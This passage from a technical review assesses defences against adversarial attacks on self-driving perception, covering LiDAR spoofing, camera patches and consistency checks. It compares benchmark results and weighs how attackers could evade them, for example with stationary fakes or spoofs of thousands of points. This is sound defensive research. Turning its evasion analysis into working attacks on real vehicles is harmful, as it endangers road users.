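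Yu and colleagues also ran PercepGuard on their attacks. It caught 95.9% of them but wrongly flagged 23.3% of genuine objects, far more than the 5% in the original paper. They attribute this to training that taught PercepGuard to associate boxes distorted by the attacks with vehicles. Man and colleagues had trained it only on genuine tracks, so the two teams may have tested differently trained versions. The comparison is better evidence that motion alone can be misleading than that PercepGuard always raises so many false alarms.

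### Two networks and one image

A vehicle can also compare different tasks performed on the same image, which requires no history. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare an object detector with an instance segmentation network, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. Two results agree if they have the same label and their boxes overlap sufficiently, for example by 50% of the area they jointly cover. The consistency score for an image is:

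C = 2 × agreements / (objects from detector + objects from segmentation)

If the detector finds ten objects, the segmentation network finds eight, and six objects match between the two, C is 12/18, or 0.67. The defence flags the image if C falls below a threshold. Both networks are trained for ordinary driving, while people choose the rule and the threshold.

The team attacked 1,000 BDD100K images by slightly changing pixels anywhere in the picture. For each of 30 pairs of networks, it measured the chance that a clean image would score higher than an attacked one. The chance was above 85% for every pair and 99.9% for the best. These figures don't give a false alarm rate, which depends on the threshold.

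The best pairs of networks had similar designs. An attack on one network in a similar pair also disrupted the other, but caused different mistakes, so hardly any objects matched. When the designs were dissimilar, the second network often kept working, and its output still partly matched the first's.

The attacks were severe, which made disagreement easier to find. One reduced a detector's average precision from 30.2 to 0.18. Weaker attacks were harder to detect. An attacker who wants a vehicle to brake needs only one fake object. If both networks correctly find ten real objects and only the detector reports the fake, C is 20/21, or about 0.95. Clean images averaged 0.91 for one of the tested pairs, so this attack would probably go undetected. Chen and colleagues report that their defence caught a physical patch aimed at traffic signs, but checking each object separately would suit attacks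 that add one fake object better than scoring the whole image.

*AD²* (2026) compares overlapping camera views and successive frames instead of tasks, but trains a supervised classifier to recognise the inconsistencies. The other defences use training and hand-written rules as follows.

| Defence | Learned or fitted | Fixed by hand | Use of attack examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-TC2 | Motion prediction | Majority vote among cells | None |
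| ADoPT | Point motion, fitted during driving | Cluster test | Used to choose settings |
| PercepGuard | Classes of genuine tracks | Labels must match | None |
| PhySense | 3D boxes, texture, behaviour, weights | Interaction rules and motion constraints | None described |
| Multi-task consistency | Detection and segmentation | Matching rule and threshold | None required |

### A fake car that stays parked

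Most of the LiDAR evidence concerns fake objects that exist for a single scan. You et al. left longer attacks to future work, and Cho et al. tested only single scans. An attacker could instead inject a fake parked car and keep it in one place on the road across successive scans.

Let p be that place and s(t) the position of the approaching vehicle. If the vehicle drives straight ahead, the car's position as measured by the sensor is:

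r(t) = p − s(t)

If a vehicle travels at 10 metres a second and its LiDAR scans ten times a second, an attacker faking a parked car ahead has to place it one metre nearer in each scan. This requires accurate tracking, but a real parked car would produce the same sequence, so a test that uses only positions and labels cannot distinguish the two.

3D-TC2 should flag the fake when it first appears. About a second later, all 20 scans that MotionNet receives contain the fake. MotionNet may then label the fake's cells as vehicle, and 3D-TC2 would accept it. The fake could still fail if MotionNet didn't label its points as vehicle even though they had fooled the detector, but nobody has tested this.

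ADoPT would probably accept the fake even sooner, because it accepts a whole cluster if even one point is old. Its results barely changed as the history varied from 2 to 15 scans, so a longer history offers little extra protection. Cho and colleagues suggest deleting false points as soon as ADoPT finds them, so they never enter the history. But ADoPT missed 2.8% of fake cars. If its misses were independent, it would miss one after an average of 36 scans, or 3.6 seconds, and the points left in the history could make it accept the fake in the next scan. With the current delay of 2.1 seconds, about 20 more scans would also arrive before the first deletion.

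A camera version of this attack could show a life-sized picture of a car on a roadside screen. PercepGuard would probably accept the picture, because its bounding box would grow as a real car's does. PhySense could reject it if the texture looked wrong or other drivers' behaviour didn't fit. However, both defences choose among types of real object and have no label for "nothing there", so they may label even an unconvincing fake as a car. The two networks in the multi-task check could also agree on a realistic picture. They are more likely to disagree about a pattern optimised to fool one of them.

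Keeping a fake LiDAR object stationary does not help an attacker evade occlusion tests. Laser pulses still reach the road behind it, so CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and the local objectness predictor have the same evidence in every scan. Comparing point counts across several scans provides another test, because a real car's count rises steeply as the sensing vehicle approaches it. A fake limited to 200 points looks normal at 20 to 25 metres but has only a tenth of the expected points at 5 to 10 metres. An attacker who can spoof 4,200 points could match this increase.

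### A pedestrian who steps out suddenly

A person who steps out from behind a van is real but does not appear in earlier scans. MotionNet therefore has no data from which to predict a pedestrian there, and 3D-TC2 would probably flag the person. ADoPT would find a new cluster with no earlier points and probably flag it too. Neither paper reports a separate false alarm rate for objects that have just come into view, although these are the real objects most likely to look like an attack.

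If ADoPT raised an alarm without deleting any points, it would probably accept a real pedestrian who has just appeared by the next scan, a tenth of a second later, but it would accept a fake just as quickly. Deleting suspicious points from the history would keep the fake out for longer, but it would also repeatedly erase the real pedestrian. ADoPT caught 95.2% of fake pedestrians. If it flagged real newcomers equally often, with independent errors, and deleted their points each time, it would take about 21 scans on average to accept the person. In those two seconds, a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 28 metres.

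PercepGuard handles this case better because it can raise an alarm only after several frames, and by then the person's movement should fit the label. PhySense can use size and texture immediately, and the multi-task check can accept the person in the first image if both networks detect them.

LiDAR defences could also check where a new object first appears. A person running at 3 metres a second moves only 0.3 metres between scans, so someone who comes out from behind a van must first appear close to the area the van was hiding. A fake injected in the middle of an open lane appears where laser pulses passed freely a tenth of a second earlier. The map of free, occupied and unknown space that Hu and colleagues built for ordinary detection contains the information needed for this check. An attacker could respond by starting the fake at the edge of a real van and moving it into the lane.

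The consequences of a false alarm also depend on what the vehicle does next. Man and colleagues recommend that PercepGuard warn the planning software instead of telling it to ignore the object. For 3D-TC2, You and colleagues likewise argue that the vehicle should put avoiding a collision first when the defence makes a mistake. If a new object appears close ahead, the vehicle could start slowing while it collects more scans. This would protect a real pedestrian, but would also let an attacker cause brief, unnecessary braking.

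## Camera patch detectors and the attack examples they need

PercepGuard and PhySense check whether an object's motion or appearance in a camera image matches the label the detector gave it, but neither locates the patch. Other defences locate the patch so that the software can blur or black out that part of the image before running the object detector. Some of these use a hand-written rule about what patches look like, and others use a network trained on pictures of patches. The network's performance depends heavily on which patches are in its training pictures.

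### Rules for edges and disorder

Optimising a patch usually produces a dense pattern in which neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, built a rule on this observation. It uses the image gradient, which measures how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next:

1. At each pixel, combine the horizontal change g₁ and the vertical change g₂ into one gradient, √(g₁² + g₂²).
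2. Rescale the gradients so that the weakest in the image is 0 and the strongest is 1.
3. Divide the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels. If the average gradient in a block is 0.1 or less, set its gradients to zero.
4. Multiply each pixel by 1 − λg, where g is its remaining gradient and λ is the smoothing strength. The product λg cannot exceed 1.

With λ at 2.3, a pixel with a gradient of 0.2 in a suspicious block keeps 54% of its brightness, and one with a gradient above about 0.43 turns black. Pixels in blocks with weaker gradients don't change.

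Naseer and colleagues tested the rule on the image classifier Inception v3, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs. A patch covering about 2% of the picture cut accuracy from 75.61% to 11.00%, and the rule restored it to 70.90%. With a patch covering 4%, the rule raised accuracy from 0.78% to 69.37%. The rule also removed useful detail from clean photographs, reducing accuracy on them to 71.05%. A weaker setting (λ = 1.5) reduced accuracy on clean photographs by only 2.9 points, but accuracy against the larger patch was then 55.67%.

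In these tests the patches lay near the border of the picture, where blacking them out rarely affects the main object. A patch on a stop sign or a pedestrian's jacket is harder to remove safely. The rule also cannot distinguish patches from leaves, gravel, railings and the lettering on signs, which all pack many edges into a small area. Although darkening a bush matters little, darkening a sign's letters could cause the error that the defence is meant to prevent.

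The rescaling in the second step makes the rule's result depend on the rest of the scene. Suppose a brick wall has an average gradient of 10 brightness levels per pixel. If the strongest gradient in the image is 250, the wall scores about 0.04 and stays unchanged. In fog, the strongest gradient might be only 50. A nearby wall with the same texture would then score about 0.2, and the rule would darken it.

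Tarchoun et al. (2023), in *Jedi*, look for disorder instead of edges. Their measure is entropy, which for a small window of the image is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of pixels in the window with a given brightness, and the sum covers all brightness levels. A window of uniform grey has an entropy of 0 bits, and one with 256 equally common levels has 8. Entropy does not depend on how the pixels are arranged, so an entropy test makes different mistakes from the gradient rule. A black and white chequerboard has strong gradients but only 1 bit of entropy, while a smoothly shaded evening sky has weak gradients but can contain many brightness levels. Foliage has many edges and many shades, so it can trigger both tests.

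Jedi also has a trained part, an autoencoder, which is a network that reconstructs its input. According to *SpaNN* (2025), a later patch defence, Jedi first keeps the areas whose entropy exceeds a threshold based on clean images. The autoencoder then fills in the likely shape of the patch, and Jedi paints over the result. It reports an attack only if this changes the output of the network it protects. This check should prevent many false alarms from foliage, because painting over a bush rarely changes which cars a detector reports. It helps less with road signs, because painting over a real sign does change the output.

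*PAD* (2024) points out that setting an entropy threshold requires knowing how both clean images and patches are distributed, and that reconstructing a patch's shape depends on training data. Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) use edge detection to find areas with high entropy and many details. On images that contained a patch, the areas they marked had an overlap score above 88% with the true patch areas. That score does not measure how often the method flags street scenes without a patch.

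### Networks trained to find patches

*Segment and Complete* (2021) replaces the rule with a segmenter, a network that labels every pixel as patch or background. Training it requires images of patches and a mask that shows exactly which pixels each patch covers. A program that pastes the patches into photographs can produce the masks automatically, much as KITTI's boxes supplied labels for the local objectness predictor. The method then works as follows:

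1. The designers train the segmenter on patched images and their masks.
2. They continue training with patches optimised to fool the segmenter itself.
3. In use, the segmenter outputs a mask for each new image.
4. A shape-completion step enlarges the mask to cover the whole patch.
5. The program removes the masked area and runs the ordinary object detector on what is left.

The fourth step guarantees that the completed mask covers the entire patch if the segmenter's mask is within a permitted Hamming distance of the true one. The Hamming distance is the number of pixels on which the two masks disagree. If a patch covers 1,600 pixels, and the segmenter finds 1,500 of them but also marks 60 background pixels, the distance is 100 + 60 = 160. One way to guarantee full coverage is to remove every possible patch shape that lies within the permitted distance of the segmenter's mask. The guarantee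 does not hold when the segmenter misses most of a patch, which is the most likely failure when the patch's pattern is unlike those in the training data.

*NAPGuard* (Wu et al., 2024) trains an object detector to find only adversarial patches, and the detector outputs a box and a confidence score. It mainly targets naturalistic patches, which look like a dog or a cartoon instead of coloured noise. During training, an added penalty makes the network's internal features for ordinary images more similar to those for specially aligned versions of the same images. In use, the detector suppresses features associated with natural appearance. Wu et al. report that the method improved detection of naturalistic patches by an average of 60.24%.

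How well a detector finds patches also depends on the images they appear in. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) ran NAPGuard on patches in five sets of images. Its average precision was 99.46 on INRIA, an older collection of pedestrian photographs, but between 42.92 and 58.15 on the other four. NAPGuard often drew its boxes too small or missed the patch, especially when the objects were small. This is a serious weakness for driving, where a pedestrian 40 metres away fills only a small part of the image.

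The same tests included PAD, which looks for regions whose content is unrelated to their surroundings. PAD also did well on INRIA, but elsewhere it sometimes mistook buildings behind pedestrians for patches. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* attributes both defences' good INRIA results to training on that dataset. This cannot explain PAD's results if, as *PAD* states, the method needs no additional training and no examples of attacks.

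### Eleven defences on the same patches

Most papers on patch defences use their own attacks and images, which makes their results hard to compare. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore tested 11 defences under the same conditions in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They used 13 attack methods and 11 object detectors to make 94 types of patch, then added these to photographs of people to produce 94,000 images. The table gives the average precision for detecting people when a patch is meant to hide them. The lowest score is the worst result across all attacks and detectors.

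| Defence | How it finds the patch | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | Generative model | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | Comparison with surroundings | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | Trained patch detector | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | Gradient rule | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Adyolo | Trained patch detector | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| Segment and Complete | Trained segmenter | 60.9 | 20.6 |
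| Jedi | Entropy rule and trained autoencoder | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | Unusually strong network features | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | Generative model | 56.2 | 12.0 |

Three defences did clearly best on average, and each finds patches in a different way. NutNet, from *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), also had the highest worst-case score. It uses a generative model, a network that learns to reproduce a kind of data, to flag areas that differ from the distribution of clean images. This makes it closer to a model of real objects than to an attack classifier. DIFFender also uses a generative model but came last. Zheng's team had to rebuild it from incomplete code, so its score is weak evidence about the original.

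The 2018 gradient rule beat two trained patch finders, Adyolo and "Segment and Complete". It also beat Jedi by almost 13 points, although Tarchoun et al. had reported that Jedi recovered up to 94% of successful attacks, compared with 75% for the gradient rule. The ranking of two defences can evidently reverse when the attacks and networks change.

Even NutNet lowered the mean score for one detector, YOLOv7, which had resisted the patches best without a defence. The score was 65.1 with no defence, 63.7 with NutNet and 77.7 with NAPGuard. A manufacturer would therefore need to test a defence with the particular detector in the vehicle.

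PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, so in its present form it is too slow for driving. NutNet takes 71 milliseconds, and Segment and Complete, the fastest, takes 44. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces one every 33 milliseconds, so even these two would have to skip frames or run on faster hardware.

The other two defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, are certified, meaning they have a mathematical guarantee for a limited number and size of patches. In a separate test with one patch and the YOLOv3 detector, they scored 68.5 and 69.2 respectively, compared with 87.4 for NutNet and 32.2 for no defence. ObjectSeeker's score barely fell when a second patch was added, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches.

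Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 of the patches and took 540 pictures of them with a phone from up to 9 metres away. The patches were less effective at greater distances and in brighter light. Defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight on, where average precision was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. PAD did worse than many other defences because it often mistook people for patches.

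All these results concern people, mostly at close range, and the benchmark's standard images are only 416 pixels square. The attackers knew the object detector but did not account for the defence, and patches designed to evade a defence got past many of the methods in the table. The benchmark is good evidence of the relative strength of patch defences for pedestrians, but it did not include vehicles or road signs.

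### Accurate masks and poor protection

Papers often judge a patch detector by how accurately it marks the patch. Zheng and colleagues found that higher accuracy did not mean better protection across the defences they compared. NAPGuard was by far the most accurate, but NutNet protected best with only average accuracy.

They measured accuracy by adding up pixels over all images:

overlap = ΣTP / Σ(TP + FP + FN)

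TP is the number of patch pixels that the defence marks, FP is the number of background pixels that it marks, and FN is the number of patch pixels that it misses. The formula weights FP and FN equally, although the two errors affect the detector differently.

Suppose a patch covers 1,000 pixels. One defence marks 4,000 pixels, including the whole patch, so its overlap is 1,000/4,000, or 25%. Another marks 320 pixels, all inside the patch, so its overlap is 320/1,000, or 32%. The second defence scores higher but leaves more than two-thirds of the patch in place, which may be enough for the attack to succeed. The first removes the whole patch, and removing the extra 3,000 pixels does little harm if they show only wall or pavement.

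PAD and Segment and Complete differ in a similar way. Against TC-EGA, an attack that covers clothing with a repeating texture, Segment and Complete had an overlap of 31.8% and improved average precision by 14.3 points, while PAD had an overlap of only 21.4% but improved average precision by 28.4 points. PAD tends to mark too much background, while Segment and Complete tends to mark too little of the patch. PAD's results with printed patches show that marking too much is safer only if the extra area contains no people.

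Patch size had a similar effect. Defences marked large patches more accurately than small ones but protected less well against the large ones. One likely reason is that a large patch covers more of the person, so even perfect removal leaves less for the detector to recognise. A team choosing a defence for a vehicle should therefore measure how many people and cars the detector finds once the defence has been applied, and use mask accuracy to diagnose failures.

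### More varied patches for training

Zheng and colleagues also retrained three of the defences on 56,400 of their images. Retraining raised average precision by a mean of 15.09 points across seven attacks.

The gains ranged from 2.7 to 67.1 points. The largest was for Segment and Complete against AdvCloak patches, where the original version had scored 4.2. *Segment and Complete* had reported that the method generalised well to unseen attacks, so this failure shows how much such a finding depends on the attacks chosen. Without the 67.1-point gain, the average is 12.5 points. The median of all 21 gains is 8.0 points, which better reflects what a typical defence gained.

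The defences improved more on AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, whose patches were not in the retraining images, than on the five attacks they had trained on.

| | Original defences | Retrained defences | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five attacks in the new training data | 68.3 | 77.9 | 9.6 |
| Two attacks left out | 27.9 | 56.6 | 28.7 |

This is encouraging evidence that variety helps with unfamiliar patches, though the original defences also had far more room to improve on the two omitted attacks. Some gaps remained wide, with Adyolo's score against AdvCloak rising only from 18.3 to 22.4. Both omitted attacks also use patterns that hide people, so they test the defences on new designs but not on a new kind of attack.

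Variety also matters for detecting naturalistic patches, against which several defences in the benchmark had little effect. Segment and Complete lowered average precision by 0.01 points against one such attack, GNAP, and marked almost none of the patch. A comparison of image statistics suggested that this happens because naturalistic patches vary more than noise-like ones, which resemble one another. A network trained mostly on noise-like patches has little basis for recognising naturalistic ones. Earlier researchers had blamed a lack of the fine, high-frequency detail that patch detectors rely on, but Zheng and colleagues measured this detail and found little difference between naturalistic patches and the rest.

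Naturalistic patches are also weaker attacks, which limits how much a defence can recover. Undefended average precision was 73.5 under GNAP but 33.9 under AdvPatch, an early noise-like design. Attack strength cannot be the whole explanation, because PAD still gained 9.7 points against GNAP. Retraining also raised NAPGuard's score against DM-NAP, another naturalistic attack, from 71.4 to 85.7.

### One patch in training, nine in the test

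In *The Unseen Adversaries* (April 2026), Kumar and Agarwal separate familiar patches from unfamiliar ones more strictly. They trained classifiers to decide whether a whole image contained a patch. They took 2,000 clean photographs from each of ImageNet and COCO, and pasted each of ten patches onto another 2,000. They trained each classifier on 60% of the clean images and 60% of the images with one patch, then tested it on the remaining images, first with the same patch and then with the other nine.

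A pre-trained network, either VGG16 or a vision transformer, turned each image into a list of features. A simpler classifier then classified the image from those features. The table shows average accuracy for the combination that did best on familiar patches and the one that did best on unfamiliar ones.

| Test | Best combination | COCO | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same patch, new photographs | VGG16 with AdaBoost | 99.3% | 99.0% |
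| Nine other patches | Vision transformer with a linear classifier | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Nine other patches with added noise | Vision transformer with a linear classifier | About 74% | About 71% |

AdaBoost, which combines many simple decisions, was among the classifiers that lost the most accuracy on new patches. A team that chose its detector by the usual test, which uses new photographs but the same patch, would have picked one that performed poorly on other patches. Kumar and Agarwal warn that near-perfect scores from such tests can give a false sense of security.

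Accuracy also depended on which patch the detector was trained on. On COCO, the transformer's accuracy on the other nine patches ranged from 73% to 86%. The weakest results with VGG16 features were only slightly better than guessing, which would score 50% if clean and patched images were equally common.

Noise alone did less damage, lowering the accuracy of one VGG16 combination on COCO from 97.8% to 95.9% when the patch was familiar. Training with noise does not seem to have helped with unfamiliar patches. Kumar and Agarwal report that accuracy after such training fell from 85.26% to 79.81% in the harder test, but these figures round to the 85% and 80% they give for a classifier trained without noise.

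An accuracy of 80% would be far too low for a moving vehicle. If the error rate were the same on clean and patched images, the classifier would wrongly flag six of the 30 clean frames that a camera records each second. The patches came from attacks on image classifiers and had only a modest effect on object detectors, such as reducing YOLOv11's average precision from 45.7 to 41.5. The study is therefore better evidence of how patch classifiers generalise than of how dangerous these ten patches would be on the road.

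### A perfect score on three known attacks

*AD²*, the supervised classifier of camera inconsistencies from February 2026, takes two successive frames from three cameras and reduces each image to 64 numbers. One part of the network compares the cameras, and another compares the two frames. A final layer labels the current frame as clean or as showing one of three attacks. The first attack uses sound waves to disturb the camera's stabiliser and blur the picture. The second makes small pixel changes that cause ghost objects, and the third uses electromagnetic interference to produce coloured strips.

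All the data came from the CARLA driving simulator, with 11,210 training examples from one route and 4,450 test examples from another. AD² classified every test example correctly. It took 0.16 milliseconds per example, which is fast enough for use in a vehicle.

The test used a new road but the same three attacks, as in Kumar and Agarwal's easier test, where classifiers reached 99%. The result doesn't show how AD² would label a fourth attack or a printed patch. AD² raised no false alarms on 1,780 clean examples, but its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.17%, at 95% confidence. At the simulator's 20 frames a second, that would be about two false alarms a minute. The upper limit is higher still because frames from one route resemble each other.

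The team compared AD² with methods that need less attack data. A hand-written sharpness measure scored 58.5%, catching all the blurred frames but none of those with ghost objects. Two anomaly detectors, which learn only what clean images look like, scored about 40%. One of them labelled every clean frame and every ghost-object frame as electromagnetic interference.

The 40% partly reflects the scoring, since a method that has never learned any attacks has no basis for naming them. But the anomaly detectors also failed at the simpler task of separating clean frames from ghost-object frames, whose features overlapped almost completely. Learning from clean data alone therefore does not guarantee a useful detector. The local objectness predictor had an advantage because it learned from pieces of labelled objects and background, while the anomaly detectors learned from features of whole images.

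### Training the detector itself on attacks

Engineers can retrain the object detector on attacked data instead of adding a separate patch detector. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with YOLOv8 and 416 pictures of stop signs in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*. They trained one version on signs with adversarial stickers and tested it on signs altered by FGSM, which changes pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. Its average precision was 40.8, compared with 72.7 for the undefended detector, so training on one attack made the detector more vulnerable to another.

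Training on a mixture of four attacks gave more even results and raised the FGSM score to 88.6. But against the stickers, the retrained detector scored 82.0, below the undefended detector's 89.0. Chen, Wang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in a network that estimates the distance to the car ahead. Under the strongest attack, mixed training cut the network's average error for cars within 20 metres from 34.5 to 5.8 metres. But for cars between 60 and 80 metres away, the retrained network underestimated the distance by 43 metres on average when random noise was added to the image. This error could make a vehicle brake hard for a car that was still far away.

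Sun and colleagues got a similar result in 2020 when they retrained two LiDAR detectors on simulated fake cars. The attack success rate fell only to 70.1% on PointPillars and 79.7% on PointRCNN, and both detectors became worse at finding the real cars that were hardest to detect. They had placed every fake where nothing blocked the sensor's view.

A fake LiDAR car is harder for a network to learn to detect than a camera patch. A patch rarely occurs in clean images, so a network can recognise it from its pattern alone. The fakes imitated partly hidden or distant cars, and their points have no feature that real cars lack. A group of 60 points might be a real car if a van stands in front of it and a fake if the road is clear. A network that ignores the van receives contradictory labels for nearly identical points, so it can accept fewer fakes only by also rejecting some real cars. This fits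 both the small gain and the loss on hidden cars.

A better training set might contain pairs of examples with the same points, labelled as a car when they appear behind a van and as background when they appear on an open road. The two examples would then differ only in whether something blocked the view. Sun and colleagues did not try this. They had more success with sequential view fusion, which changes the inputs to make the evidence of blocking easier to use.

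### Which stages need attack data

A defence can use attack examples to train a network, set thresholds or measure performance. Claims that a method needs no attack examples usually refer only to training. The table lists the three uses separately.

| Defence | Fitting | Setting thresholds | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Gradients Smoothing | None | None; people fixed the values | Two patch attacks |
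| PAD | None | None, according to its designers | Patched images |
| Jedi | Training data for patch shapes | Clean images and knowledge of patches | Patched images |
| CARLO | None | Genuine cars and 600 simulated fakes | Copied, simulated and optimised fakes |
| Shadow-Catcher | Ghost and genuine shadows, for the final classifier | Scenes with injected fakes | The same scenes |
| ADoPT | None | Clean and attacked scans | Simulated fakes |
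| Local objectness predictor | None; genuine scenes with labelled boxes | None required | Three injection attacks |
| Segment and Complete, NAPGuard | Images with marked patches | Patched images help balance misses and false alarms | Patched images |
| AD² | Labelled clean and attacked frames | Learned along with the classifier | The same three attacks on a new route |
| LiDAR detectors retrained on fakes | 100 simulated fakes | None; default confidence threshold | Simulated fakes of 60 points |

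A defence that uses attack data only to set thresholds depends less on that data than one that is trained on it. CARLO could still run with cut-offs taken from genuine cars alone, but a supervised classifier such as AD² cannot be trained without examples of attacks, because it learns from them what to recognise.

Whether the threshold of the local objectness predictor needs attack examples depends on how a team chooses it. The team can use clean scenes to measure how many genuine objects each setting would delete, then choose a tolerable loss. But clean scenes do not show how many fakes would survive, so a team that wants to balance the two has to run attacks. The threshold then depends on those attacks, even though the network does not.

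Every defence in the table needs attack data for evaluation. A few hundred examples can expose a serious weakness, whereas training a patch finder may take tens of thousands. The evaluation attacks should differ from those used to fit the defence or set its thresholds. Shadow-Catcher and AD² do not meet this condition, so their scores probably overstate how well they would work against new attacks.

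### What simulated attacks may miss

Nearly all the attack data in these studies is simulated. Sun and colleagues had only two finely controlled fakes from a real laser, with 47 and 140 points, because their equipment could place points no more precisely than about 10 centimetres. Those two fakes still fooled the three detectors in 75% to 98% of scenes, so the basic danger shown in simulation was real. The simulation was less useful for predicting how attacks would grow, because the fakes used to set CARLO's thresholds were limited to 200 points and newer equipment can inject thousands.

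Printed patches also look different from digitally pasted ones. Ink reproduces colours imperfectly, cloth folds, and the camera adds blur. PAD fell in the ranking when Zheng and colleagues photographed real prints, which shows that digital tests can favour the wrong defence. *AD²* likewise simulated the acoustic attack by blurring finished images, whereas the real attack disturbs the camera's stabiliser during recording.

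Simulated data can also make detection too easy. A program that pastes a patch into a photograph may leave an unnaturally sharp edge or lighting that does not match the scene, and a network could learn these signs instead of anything about attacks. Kumar and Agarwal's clean photographs had nothing pasted onto them, so their classifiers might partly have learned to recognise any pasted picture. Pasting harmless posters into some of the clean photographs would test this. If the classifiers flagged the posters, they would probably also flag advertisements on buses and stickers on car bumpers.

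The clean examples can also be too simple. Rain on a lens, low sun and a failing camera all make images abnormal without any attacker. AD² was trained on clean frames from a single simulated route, which may have included few such conditions. On a real road, it might label a smeared lens as one of its three attacks, since those are the only alternatives to "clean" that it has learned. Adding recordings from dirty, wet and damaged cameras to the clean class would reduce this risk without more attack data.

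## What happens when the attack is of a new kind

Kumar and Agarwal's patch classifiers were far less accurate on unfamiliar patches, even though every attack in their tests was a patch. LiDAR attacks can differ from one another much more than these patches did. An attacker may arrange false points in a new pattern with the same equipment, or use stronger equipment that injects more points than a defence's designers expected. False measurements may also reach the sensor through a new physical channel, such as a mirror. The attacker may also have a new goal, such as hiding a real car instead of faking one.

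Published tests of LiDAR defences cover new patterns fairly well and the other kinds of novelty hardly at all.

| Defence | New pattern | More than 200 points | New channel | New goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | Optimised points, fakes at 30 m, adaptations of two other attacks | No | No | Removal |
| Sequential view fusion | Optimised points | No | No | No |
| Shadow-Catcher | Three injection attacks | No | No | Spoiling the shadows of real objects |
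| Local objectness predictor | Three injection attacks | No | No | Making the detector mislabel real objects |
| 3D-TC2 | Dense and sparse fakes | No | No | No |
| ADoPT | Dense and sparse fakes, with settings chosen for each | No | No | No |

All three injection attacks were new to the local objectness predictor, because its training included no attacks. Xiao and colleagues also injected points around real pedestrians and cyclists to make the detector label them as vehicles, and report that the predictor worked against this too. That is plausible, since a person with a few extra points still has far fewer than a car would at the same distance. CARLO also stopped optimised points that were not used to set its thresholds, but not fakes 30 metres away. The column for new channels is empty because Xiao and colleagues used computed points instead of Yang's printed object.

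### Thousands of points instead of 200

In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) studied laser attacks on nine LiDARs. With improved equipment, they injected at least 6,131 points into a single VLP-16 scan indoors and 6,514 outdoors in daylight, across more than 80 degrees of its view. They could also choose the pattern of points in advance, and produced the outlines of a car and a person. Points typically landed within about 10 centimetres of their intended positions, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans.

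A nearby car returns about 2,000 points across 15 degrees, whereas earlier attackers had produced 200 points across less than 8 degrees. CARLO, sequential view fusion and Shadow-Catcher all depend on attackers being unable to close this gap. Sato and colleagues conclude that this condition no longer holds, because an attacker who can draw a complete car does not need detectors to accept a sparse one. They did not run any of the three defences, but inferred this from their measurements.

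The earlier example, in which a real car stops 2,000 of 2,100 laser pulses, supports their reasoning. The table shows how CARLO's penetration ratio g changes as a fake covers more pulses.

| Object in the box | Points inside | Points behind | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real car, clear view | 2,000 | 100 | 0.05 |
| Fake of 200 points | 200 | 1,900 | 0.90 |
| Fake of 1,000 points | 1,000 | 1,100 | 0.52 |
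| Fake covering 98.5% of the car's pulses | 1,970 | 130 | 0.06 |
| Fake covering all of the car's pulses | 2,000 | 100 | 0.05 |

In one indoor test, Sato and colleagues managed to inject 98.5% of the points within the attacked sector. At full coverage, CARLO's slower check fails too. It traces each pulse to the point the LiDAR recorded, which lies on the surface of the fake object, so the space behind that surface appears blocked. Shadow-Catcher finds an ordinary shadow because the scan contains no ground points behind the fake. In the front view that sequential view fusion uses, the fake is a compact patch with no background showing through.

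Small gaps in the fake would probably not expose it. If 30 of the 2,000 pulses reached the road, the stray points could push Shadow-Catcher's score above its threshold. But its classifier looks for clusters of at least six points, and 30 points scattered over a long shadow would rarely form one. Without a cluster, the classifier would classify the fake as a real object whose shadow someone had tampered with.

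The figure of 2,000 points comes from a LiDAR with 64 beams, whereas the VLP-16 has 16. On the VLP-16, 6,523 points across 82.7 degrees is about 79 per degree, or roughly 1,180 in a 15-degree window. This lower count does not help the defences, because the share of pulses covered matters more than the number of points, and a real car cannot return more points than that on the same sensor.

It is unclear whether an attacker could cover a whole car on a 64-beam LiDAR like the one used for KITTI. Cao and colleagues argued in 2019 that an attacker could reach no more vertical angles on a 64-beam sensor than on a 16-beam one, because both sweep through their angles in about the same time. If that still holds, a fake would cover about a quarter of the car's pulses, or 500 points, g would be 0.76, and CARLO might well catch the fake.

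The choice of sensor limits the attack further. Sato and colleagues measured injection on seven of the nine LiDARs and could place a chosen pattern only on the VLP-16, a 2016 model. They injected 9,711 false points into the VLP-32c, but it fires two lasers at once, so the points always came in pairs at the same distance. The newer models vary the timing or form of their pulses, so an attacker cannot predict them. The assumption behind the three defences therefore fails on the VLP-16, but newer sensors help to keep it true.

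These measurements used a stationary LiDAR. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tracks a moving vehicle and keeps the laser aimed at its sensor. Zhang and colleagues, who use results from this work in the ATLAS benchmark, report that 1,000 points arranged as a wall were enough to trigger emergency braking. If driving software brakes for obstacles that the detector has not labelled, a defence that checks only labelled boxes would not examine such a wall.

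### Whether the objectness predictor makes the same assumption

No one has published a test of the local objectness predictor against thousands of points, but its design suggests how it would perform. Xiao and colleagues call the relation between depth and density inimitable, but say it is hard to imitate "with existing technology and methods", which implies that the barrier is technical and that better equipment could remove it.

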